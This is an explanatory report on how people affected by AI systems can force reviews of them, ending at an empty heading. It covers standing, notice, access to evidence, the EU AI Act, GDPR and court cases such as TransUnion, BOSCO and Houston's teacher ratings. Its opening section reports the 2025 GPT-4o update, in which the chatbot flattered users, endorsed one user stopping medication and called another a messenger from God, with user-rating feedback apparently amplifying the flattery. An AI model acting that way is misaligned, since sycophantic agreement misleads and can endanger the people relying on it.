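# How people affected by an AI system can force a review of it

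## What it means to force a review of an AI system

Organizations use AI systems to score loan applicants, shortlist job candidates, draw up shifts, grade exams and pick out benefit claims for investigation. Reviewing such a system means re-examining something it produced, or whether it should be used at all. Usually the organization that built or bought the system decides when to do this, but sometimes a law, a collective agreement or an internal rule lets an affected person start a review. An affected person is anyone whose work, money, health, rights or opportunities an AI system changes, including people who never use it. A person has standing if they can start a procedure that someone else must carry out. People without standing can still complain, and complaints sometimes work very well.

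Users' complaints worked in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of their reports: ChatGPT had praised an absurd business idea, endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication, and insisted that another was a messenger from God. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage for two days and knew by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. They changed its general instructions that night. On Monday 28 April they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy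 in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI also had user feedback before the release, but it was misleading. The update's training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and OpenAI later judged that this had probably amplified the flattery. The company then tried the model on a small group of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but management decided to release it because users liked it.

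*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the later complaints were essential to the rollback and that they succeeded because they went viral, with no formal system for collecting them. The posts were probably not the only cause, since OpenAI lists user feedback alongside other signals it was monitoring. But the point about virality still holds, because nearly every user could reproduce the flattery and the results were funny or alarming enough to share. Complaints about a fault that hurt a few hundred people in a dull way would have been much less likely to succeed.

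Nobody outside OpenAI could have required the rollback. The company decided that the model had fallen short, chose the remedy and wrote the explanation. Three months later Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after users objected. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 public posts from the Keep4o campaign that followed. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though it acknowledged that some users would find the decision frustrating. The company was free to decide either way, both when it restored the model and when it retired it over users' objections.

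### Being heard and having standing

A common account of accountability, from the political scientist Mark Bovens, helps identify what those users lacked. In his model, an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to 43 real disputes over AI. In the paper's terms, people who contest a system go beyond ordinary feedback by making explicit demands of an identifiable organization and claiming the position of a forum. Claiming that position doesn't give them a forum's powers. ChatGPT's users asked questions and passed judgment, and OpenAI did explain itself, but it had no obligation to do so, and the only consequence users could impose was bad publicity.

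Publicity can make an organization give way, but not reliably. Some of the disputes that Pi and colleagues describe ended that way, but they found that success was often partial or reversible, and that it depended on things like public visibility and whether the organization had a workable alternative to the system. OpenAI could give way easily because it had the previous week's model ready to switch back on. Elsewhere organizations denied responsibility, restricted the channels for complaint or delayed, and an organization with no duty to answer anyone can do all of that without breaking any rule.

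Even a binding duty may leave affected people without standing to enforce it, because it may be owed to someone else. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. The study draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework requires agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but it creates no enforceable right. An agency that sends no notice has breached a duty to its superiors, and the resident who should have been notified has no right to invoke. The state has assigned responsibility and set dates for the missing protections, so this may change. Protections can also be removed. A 2024 federal memorandum required US agencies to give people notice and a way to opt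 out, but its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements.

### The four parts of a review right

A right to a review has four parts, and a weakness in any of them can make the others useless:

- who may ask for the review;
- what sets it off, which may be a request, a date, an accident or a certain number of reports (the trigger);
- what the other side must then do;
- what happens to the system in the meantime.

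If ChatGPT's users had held the right to force a review in April 2025, any user or user's relative might have been able to report dangerous advice. After a set number of reports, OpenAI would have had to investigate and publish its reasons within, say, ten days, and run the previous version until it did. Dai and colleagues sketch a similar process, with a rollback as one possible consequence, but in theirs OpenAI itself collects the reports and acts on them.

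Writers on the subject have paid most attention to the first three parts. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look". Its practical test is whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. Gaikwad and colleagues ask of any rule who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain and who has authority to correct it. Both are good tests, but a rule could pass either one while the system ran unchanged throughout the review. A system that decides 200 applications a day would decide more than 36,000 during a six-month review.

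The third and fourth parts together determine how much force a right has. From weakest to strongest, the steps are these:

1. A complaint that the recipient may ignore. The posts about GPT-4o belong here, and so does the thumbs-down button.
2. A duty to give a reasoned answer. The recipient must explain what happened, and may then leave everything as it was.
3. A duty to re-examine. Somebody with authority to change the result has to look at it afresh.
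4. A suspension. Use of the system stops, entirely or for certain cases, while somebody decides.
5. A veto. The system cannot start, or cannot continue, without the consent of whoever holds the veto or a binding ruling in its place. Some works councils, which are bodies that a firm's employees elect, have this power over workplace technology.

Actual rules often fall between two steps. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, has examples near the bottom. Under Article 85, *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, any person or organization with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. This is a little above the first step, because the authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article gives the complainant no right to a reasoned answer. Article 86, *Right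 to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, reaches the second step. When certain high-risk systems have helped to make a decision about a person, that person can demand a clear explanation of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision, but the organization does not have to reconsider it.

A more forceful right can also do more harm, and that harm may fall on other people who depend on the system. The Keep4o campaigners were affected persons too, and the harm they complained of was losing a model. If people whom GPT-4o had flattered into danger had been able to suspend it, they could have taken away something that some of the campaigners valued. Administrators also worry about excessive contestation and attempts to game a system. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, traces both to people's wish to control the outcome, especially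 where they feel that the system does not represent their values. These concerns are reasons to match the force of a right to the harm at stake, but they are weak reasons for leaving people at the first step, where the organization alone decides whether a harm deserves attention.

### One decision or the whole system

In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the authorities in England used an algorithm to set A-level grades, which university places depend on. A student who appealed against her own grade was asking for a decision-level review, a second look at one person's outcome. Students who marched against the algorithm wanted a system-level review, an examination of whether and how anyone should use the system. The protesters forced the authorities to withdraw the algorithm, and Pi and colleagues count this among the best-known successes of its kind.

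A reviewer of a single decision will normally ask whether the system applied its rule correctly to that person. If the rule itself is bad, a decision that applied it correctly will stand, and even a successful appeal leaves the rule in place for the next applicant. Participants in *Two Means to an End Goal* similarly criticized individual contestation for mostly serving individual interests and having less potential to change the system. A system-level review can fail to help people the system has already affected. The GPT-4o rollback protected everyone who opened ChatGPT the following week, but did nothing for anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. In July, Georgetown Law was still asking whether and how OpenAI had informed those people.

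A well-made scheme therefore needs a way to move from one level to the other. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for AI in public space, has four tiers. Residents could ask for the correction of inaccurate public information, contest a particular output, or contest a use that goes beyond the system's agreed scope and request a pause while somebody reviews it. When harms are systematic, residents or groups could trigger an audit or a review of whether to decommission the system. One resident sees only one case and can seldom show that a harm is systematic, which is why Dai and colleagues want to pool reports from many people.

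### Providers, deployers and agents

A person who wants a review also has to ask the right organization. Article 3 of the AI Act separates two roles that most countries' debates now recognize in some form. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, though people who use one for private purposes are not deployers. If a supermarket chain buys a tool that ranks job applications, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Only the chain decides which applicants to reject, and it can stop using the tool right away, but it probably cannot retrain it. The software company can change the tool for every customer at once. A firm that builds a tool for its own use holds both roles. Article 3 does not define "affected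 person", although Article 86 grants its right to affected persons.

AI agents make the roles harder to apply. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting in other software, with little human direction between steps. A shop's agent might read a customer's message, look up the order, refuse a refund and flag the account for fraud before any employee sees the case. The customer would know about the refusal but perhaps not the flag, and a review of the refusal would not necessarily cover the flag. The Act's definition of an AI system, which covers "varying levels of autonomy", is broad enough to include such agents.

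### The EU AI Act and its timetable

Much of the law on forcing a review is European, and the AI Act is now central to it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts uses of AI by risk, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It bans a few uses, such as reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping, data quality and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed. All other systems, about 85% of the total by an estimate made during drafting, carry no obligations. Most of the Act's duties are ones that providers and deployers owe to public authorities, much as in product safety law. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, did not include the right to complain in Article 85 or the right to an explanation in Article 86.

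High-risk systems are either stand-alone systems used in sensitive fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, or AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The stand-alone rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. For job applicants rejected by a ranking tool, the Act's requirements on human oversight and record-keeping will therefore take effect sixteen months later than planned.

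Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that later units of the same model are also exempt if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline. A private employer could therefore use a hiring tool released in 2027 for years without the high-risk rules ever applying to it.

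Other parts of the Act already apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the bans, the disclosure duties and the rules on general-purpose models. New bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December. People can now complain about breaches of these rules under Article 85. Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, but it covers only high-risk systems, and they did postpone the provisions that classify a system as high-risk. Anyone who demands an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027 is therefore likely to face a dispute about whether the right has taken effect.

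## Deciding who may ask for a review

The narrowest rule on standing lets only people who can prove that a system has already harmed them ask for a review, and the widest lets anyone ask. Most real rules fall between these, or let someone ask on behalf of the people affected. If the rule excludes someone, their request is rejected before they can argue that the system is bad.

### Only people who have suffered harm

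US federal courts apply a narrow rule. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies, sold businesses an add-on that checked customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it produced many false matches. Sergio Ramirez learned of his in 2011, when a car dealership refused to sell him a Nissan because his name was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy the car in her own name.

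Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts on their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeal court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held that only 1,853 of them could sue, because TransUnion had sent misleading reports about them to other businesses during the seven months at issue. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's own files. The Court compared these alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer, and found no concrete harm. Congress had allowed consumers to sue over breaches of the credit reporting law, but the Court held that a breach is not in itself an injury.

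A plaintiff in federal court must show that they have a concrete injury, that the defendant probably caused it, and that a court order would probably redress it. Physical and financial harm easily qualify, and so do some less tangible harms that American courts have traditionally recognized, such as damage to reputation. The Supreme Court's main argument for this rule was that the Constitution gives the executive the job of enforcing the law on the public's behalf, and that private plaintiffs don't answer to voters. The rule also has the practical advantage of keeping out people with no stake in the outcome.

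The drawback is that people have to wait. Each of the 6,332 had a file marking them as a possible terrorist, and any of them might have had the same problem as Ramirez at their next credit check. Four of the nine justices dissented. The ruling still leaves room for system-level review, because it limits claims for damages more tightly than claims for an order to prevent harm. Someone facing an imminent and substantial risk of harm can still ask a federal court for such an order.

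### Anyone the system affects

A wider rule requires no proof of past harm, only that the system affects the person. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act works partly like this. It requires a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, but the person need only consider that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rule that depends on a decision is easy to apply, because a decision is normally about a particular person, but it misses people whom the system affects without deciding anything about them.

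South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines an affected person as someone "whose life, physical safety, and fundamental rights are significantly affected" by AI products or services, according to an English summary by NYCU, a Taiwanese university. The definition does not mention decisions and could cover a great many people, but the Act gives them very few rights they can use.

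Park (2026) explains in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that the duties to notify and protect are owed to "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service. Under the science ministry's guidelines, a company that buys a hiring tool is a user, so the tool's developer owes these duties to the company but not to the job applicant, who is an affected person. Under the Act's general principles, affected persons should be able to get an explanation where this is feasible, but the principles include no procedure for demanding one. According to Park, only the provision on impact assessments protects affected persons, and it only requires businesses to "endeavor" to carry one out, with no fine if they don't. Park objects that "AI does not read contracts to decide whom to affect" and points out that environmental law protects everyone whom a dangerous product may reach, including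 people who never bought it. The civil society network APC (2025) also listed inadequate rights and remedies for affected persons among the Act's faults.

The law may change. On 2 September 2026, twelve lawmakers introduced a bill that would let people object to an AI system's judgment, demand an explanation of it and have it re-examined. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and could order corrections, according to *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (김, 2026). But *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reported that in November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. That makes a separate statute less likely, though lawmakers could still add the bill's rights to the Basic Act. *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reported that drafting of amendments began in September and that the drafters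 might write alternative versions of the most disputed articles.

### How far "affected" can stretch

Political philosophers face a similar problem when they ask who should have a vote. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its appeal to the intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

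Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, began with the version of the principle in which only people whom a decision actually affects may take part. Nobody can list those people in advance, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who takes part. Goodin concluded that the list must include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. Since almost anything could come up for decision, practically everyone would get a vote on practically everything. He accepted that as the ideal and treated narrower electorates as compromises.

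Reviews of AI systems can have the same circular problem. It often takes a review to find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages older applicants. If applicants must prove that the tool disadvantaged them before they may ask for a review, they need its findings before it can begin. It is therefore better to let people ask for a review when they can show a possible effect, without requiring them to prove it.

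Critics object that a principle that includes nearly everyone cannot draw the boundary it was meant to draw. It could also let many people with trivial interests outvote a few with a great deal at stake. One reply is to set a threshold, as the Korean definition does with "significantly", although someone then has to judge what is significant. Another is to give people influence in proportion to their stakes. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* contrasts this with giving all affected people an equal chance to take part, and finds that proportional influence better fits a view of democracy as a way of adding up interests.

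The objection is also weaker against a right to request a review than against a right to vote, because an extra request mostly takes up the reviewer's time, while an extra voter dilutes everyone else's vote. The reviewer can also answer fifty requests about the same fault with one investigation. A designer could sensibly let almost anyone ask for a system to be re-examined, but let only people with a serious stake, or their representatives, suspend it, because a suspension can hurt others who rely on the system.

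### Anyone at all

Article 85 of the AI Act gives the right to complain to "any natural or legal person", as quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* from the consolidated text of July 2026. The law firm Steptoe, in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, interprets this to mean that complainants need no specific interest, legal standing or proof of damage.

The European Commission's *Recital 170* helps to explain why the right to complain is so broad. EU and national law already offer remedies to people whom AI systems have harmed, and the right to complain adds to those. The person complaining is closer to an informant than a claimant. This role suits an engineer who sees a fault before it hurts anyone, or a researcher who finds one by testing. In *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the Commission calls individuals' complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement.

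But complainants must suspect a breach of the Act, so they cannot use Article 85 to challenge a system that is harmful but lawful. A legislature can also more easily let many people complain when it promises them as little as this article does.

### Representatives, associations and minimum numbers

Many people cannot pursue a review themselves because they lack the time, the evidence or the nerve to challenge an employer. Someone else can hold the right for them. In Germany, the elected works council must agree before an employer introduces technology that monitors employees' behavior or performance, a power no individual employee has. A council can compare what happens to different workers, and nobody has to complain in their own name. But its mandate comes from the firm's staff, so it is not the obvious body to speak for customers or rejected applicants, and a majority on the council may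 care little about a problem that affects only a few people.

Associations can act for people outside the firm. Under Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, a person can authorize a non-profit body active in data protection to complain or go to court on their behalf. Member states may also allow such bodies to act without anyone's authorization. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a German consumer federation could sue without authorization and without naming any victim, as long as the data processing could affect the rights of identifiable people.

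The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 does something similar for consumers. Governments approve "qualified entities", mostly consumer associations, which can sue companies for breaching any of a list of EU laws that now includes the AI Act. An entity that wants a court to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money. This comes close to a right to force a system-level review, but it protects people only as consumers, so an association cannot use it for workers in a dispute with their employer. Associations are also unelected and choose their own cases, and a group with no well-funded association behind it may wait a long time.

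A legislature can also require a minimum number of people. Germany's law implementing the directive lets an association sue only if it plausibly shows that the case may affect the claims of at least 50 consumers. Such a minimum keeps out isolated grievances and gives some assurance that the fault lies in the system, but it also excludes a fault that ruins ten people. If the affected people must come forward themselves, they first have to find each other. The German rule avoids that difficulty because the association must show how many people the case may affect but doesn't need their signatures.

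### Three hard cases

An AI system that decides which users of a website see a job advert may hardly ever show it to women. A woman who would have applied then doesn't know that the job existed. Under a harm rule she would have to prove that she would have seen the advert, applied and had a real chance. The AI Act classes systems for targeting job adverts as high-risk, but it is doubtful whether leaving her out counts as a "decision" under Article 86. An association is better placed to show discrimination because it can place test adverts and count who sees them. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights foundation, brought a case against Meta, and in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job adverts on Facebook. The institute's findings are not binding, but an individual applicant would probably not have obtained one.

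Doctors at a hospital start using an AI tool to write referral letters, and the clerk who checks the letters now has twice as many. She doesn't use the tool, which makes no decision about her and may hold no data on her. She could complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, but the hospital has probably not breached the Act. A Korean amendment bill would add AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation or personnel management to the regulated "high-impact" category (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The bill would probably not cover the clerk either, because the tool adds to her work but doesn't allocate it. The all-affected principle plainly includes her. In practice, her best chance of getting a review is through an elected staff representative, who routinely deals with workload. A hospital without one could write an internal rule that lets anyone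 whose job is changed by a new tool ask for a review.

A biased model can harm members of a group without anyone being able to tell which ones. Suppose that a lender's model refuses 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group, and that a fair model would have refused only 900 of them. Each applicant can show that they were refused, but the chance that they were wrongly refused is only one in ten. If each must prove that bias probably caused their refusal, all 1,000 fail, although 100 of them were certainly harmed. A court could avoid this by treating the unequal chance of getting a loan as the injury, which would give all 1,000 standing. Otherwise, the claim needs someone who can act on the figures for the whole group, such as an association or a regulator. A rule that sets a minimum number of people for a review helps here only if it counts everyone the model may have harmed, because hardly anyone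 could say that they are one of the 100.

### Frivolous and strategic requests

All three cases favor wide standing, but wide standing also lets in people who complain out of habit, spite or commercial interest. The harm rule in *TransUnion* is an effective but crude filter. It would exclude cranks, but it also excluded 6,332 people who had false alerts on their files.

European law mostly limits which requests an authority must handle, rather than who may make them. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority may refuse a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" request or charge a reasonable fee for it, but the authority has to prove that the request fits that description. Austria's authority tried to use this rule against a man who had sent it 77 similar complaints in about 20 months. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the number alone was not enough and that the authority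 had to show an abusive intention. This seems right for AI systems, since a person whom automated systems keep rejecting may have 77 genuine complaints. Charging a fee for every request would be worse, because it would mainly deter people with little money.

Associations face different checks. To bring cross-border cases under the Representative Actions Directive, an entity must be non-profit and independent, and must have worked publicly for consumers for at least twelve months. Courts can dismiss manifestly unfounded cases early, and the losing side generally pays the costs. The directive also bars a defendant's competitors from funding an action for compensation against it.

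Competitors who complain openly are a harder problem. Article 85 allows their complaints because a company is a legal person. A rival may want to slow down a product launch or learn how a system works, but it may also have the expertise to spot a breach that no customer would notice. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), one German pharmacist sued another over customers' data in online orders. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR allows national law to give competitors such a claim, and reasoned that their lawsuits can strengthen data protection.

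Barring competitors from asking for a review would therefore exclude useful information. Limiting what they can gain by complaining is safer. An authority can investigate a rival's complaint without showing the rival confidential documents, and can require evidence of serious harm before it suspends a product. The target of a false complaint then has to spend some time on paperwork, but its product stays on the market.

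## Finding out that AI was used and getting the evidence

People cannot ask for a review of a system they don't know about. In Spain, vulnerable households apply through an electricity company for a discount on their electricity bills. The company types the applicant's details into BOSCO, government software that returns a green or a red flag. The company must follow the flag, and BOSCO gives no reasons when it rejects someone. An applicant who assumes that a clerk misread her documents will send them again, and BOSCO will probably reject her again.

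To challenge a refusal properly, a person has to find out that a program produced it and then get evidence of what the program did wrong. Getting the evidence is usually harder, because the program's developer may treat how it works as a trade secret.

### Notice from the organization

Article 26 of the AI Act requires two kinds of notice. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them. A deployer whose high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026), deployers have a grace period for this second duty. Lawmakers also postponed the duty to workers, so neither duty applies to stand-alone systems before December 2027. After that, a deployer that fails to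 give notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, under the penalty rules that Eduverse reproduces.

Some other duties to notify people already apply. Under the GDPR, an organization that makes fully automated decisions with serious effects must tell people so without being asked, although it will often do this in a long privacy policy. The AI Act's disclosure duties, which cover chatbots and emotion recognition systems, also apply already, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026).

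A general notice may be enough for a works council to start asking questions, but it helps an individual less. A job applicant who reads that a company uses automated tools in recruitment still doesn't know whether a tool ranked her last, or whether anybody looked at the ranking. If an advertising system never showed a woman the job, she will probably get no notice, because the employer doesn't know she exists.

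### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the deployer, the organisation using the AI system, to explain a particular decision. A rejected job applicant would therefore ask the employer, not the software company. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, which covers stand-alone high-risk uses, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

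Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies even when an employee of the deployer made the final decision. It is wider in this respect than the GDPR, whose special rules on automated decisions apply only when the decision is based solely on automated processing.

The exclusions are fairly broad:

- Safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the electricity supply, are on the Annex III list, but Article 86 leaves them out.
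- AI inside regulated products such as medical devices is not on the list.
- EU or national law can exempt particular uses.
- Where another EU law already gives the same right, the person has to use that law instead.

There may also be a gap when one company runs the system and another makes the decision. For example, if a credit agency sells a score to a phone company, the phone company could argue that it did not use an AI system, and the agency could argue that it did not make the decision.

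It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 already applies, because lawmakers postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not postpone Article 86. A claimant can argue that the right applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives for this right. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the 2026 amendment did not change that date. Cuatrecasas identifies the postponed obligations as sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The claimant could add that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which is already public.

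A deployer would reply that the list has no effect until Article 6, one of the postponed rules, applies. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, so until then nobody can be certain which systems count. Providers' duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output also starts later, so a deployer might honestly be unable to explain what its system did.

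The deployer's argument looks slightly stronger, because a right that depends on high-risk systems makes little sense before the rules that define them apply. But a challenger loses nothing by citing Article 86 alongside the GDPR. Enforcement is also weak, because the Act's list of fines for deployers covers breaches of Article 26 but not Article 86. Any penalty for refusing an explanation will therefore depend on national law.

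### Access to the logic of an automated decision

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organization whether it is processing their personal data, get a copy, and ask whether it has made an automated decision about them, even if they only suspect that a system was involved. The organization normally has a month to answer. If it did make such a decision, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

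The leading ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not properly explained its assessment. The agency gave CK no further information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so.

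CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that she needed:

- the personal data that the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert would also have given her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

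The Court of Justice put more weight on whether CK could understand the answer. It held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not easily understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If CK learned that she would have passed had she lived longer at her current address, she could check whether the agency had the right address, or argue that the rule was unfair. The agency would also have to explain any difference between the good score it had reported to her and the bad score that led to the refusal.

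Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A company therefore cannot end the matter by claiming secrecy, but a challenger may have to rely on an official to examine evidence that she never sees. The process can also be slow. The Court ruled more than five years after CK's first victory.

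### Public registers and freedom-of-information requests

People can also learn about a system from a public register, which is especially useful to journalists and associations looking for systems to investigate. The AI Act provides for an EU database in which public authorities must record their use of most high-risk systems, but private deployers generally don't have to record theirs.

Public registers can be incomplete, so a system's absence from one is weak evidence that nobody is using it. Chile's transparency council recommends that public bodies publish details of their automated systems in a special section of their websites. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026) reports that in 2026 the council examined ten bodies that had such a section and tested how others answered requests for information. Five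 institutions, including the public health insurer and the electoral service, did not hand over everything requested, and one body missed the legal deadline.

Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents that a public body holds, and in Spain the person asking doesn't have to give a reason. Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public institutions, used this right to investigate BOSCO. In *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (Civio, 2019), it reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount, although the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed a complicated process, faulty software and the lack of information about refusals. It found errors that included wrongly refusing widows and making large families give a form of consent that the rules did not require.

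Civio requested BOSCO's source code in 2018. The Spanish transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code, and two courts agreed. The courts accepted that the code was the state's intellectual property and that attackers could find weaknesses in it and use them to reach tax records or the files of domestic violence victims.

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court overturned those rulings in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). It gave little weight to the government's intellectual property, because the government had created the program for a public purpose and was not trying to profit from it. A confidentiality agreement or a ban on sharing the code could reduce the risk of misuse. The court noted that the security risk described in an official expert report was common to all software. If that risk justified secrecy, the government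 could withhold the code of every public program. The court also thought outside scrutiny could make a program safer by exposing weaknesses early.

The Tribunal Supremo held that the government's functional explanation of BOSCO was not enough, because only the code would show exactly whether the program followed the legal rules. This is probably compatible with the European ruling that a formula was not enough for CK, because CK wanted to contest one score, while Civio wanted to check a program applied to everyone. A person appealing a decision usually needs an explanation she can act on, while a review of the whole system may need the code. The Spanish court also weighed the interests in this particular case, so courts might treat a program with greater security risks or a private owner differently.

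Despite the ruling, Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025 and planned to spend part of 2026 enforcing the judgment. It has documented more than a thousand transparency rulings that Spanish public bodies failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025. But the ministry had to release the system's functional analysis in response to the earlier requests, and Civio has published it with other documents from the case in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

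### When the supplier keeps the formula

Houston's school district rejected its teachers' requests for information partly because it had never seen the formula used to rate them. From 2011 to 2015, the district rated many teachers with EVAAS, a system that compares the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores, and Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how. The district still made low scores a reason not to renew a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

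The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district did not audit the scores, and the teachers' expert failed to reproduce them despite having much better access than any teacher. Correcting one score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which was expensive and could change everyone else's score. A teacher who wanted to verify her own score would therefore have needed the data behind all of them.

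The Houston court relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, and an appeal court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process had entitled the controllers to test the evidence themselves. The Houston court applied the same principle to secret algorithms. It reasoned that if an agency's secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", and it did not require SAS to disclose anything. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court in Idaho had already used due process against a formula for disabled people's care budgets.

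The Houston ruling let the due-process claim about checking the scores go ahead, but rejected the claims that the scoring was irrational, too vague or a breach of equal protection. The case was then settled before a final ruling. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores while the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

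With this approach, challengers don't have to fight over the formula, because the deployer must stop relying on a score that nobody can check. But it didn't give the teachers a way to find out whether their own scores were right. It also depends on a public body threatening something the Constitution protects, such as a teacher's contract, so an employee of a private American company could not use it.

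### The minimum evidence for a challenge

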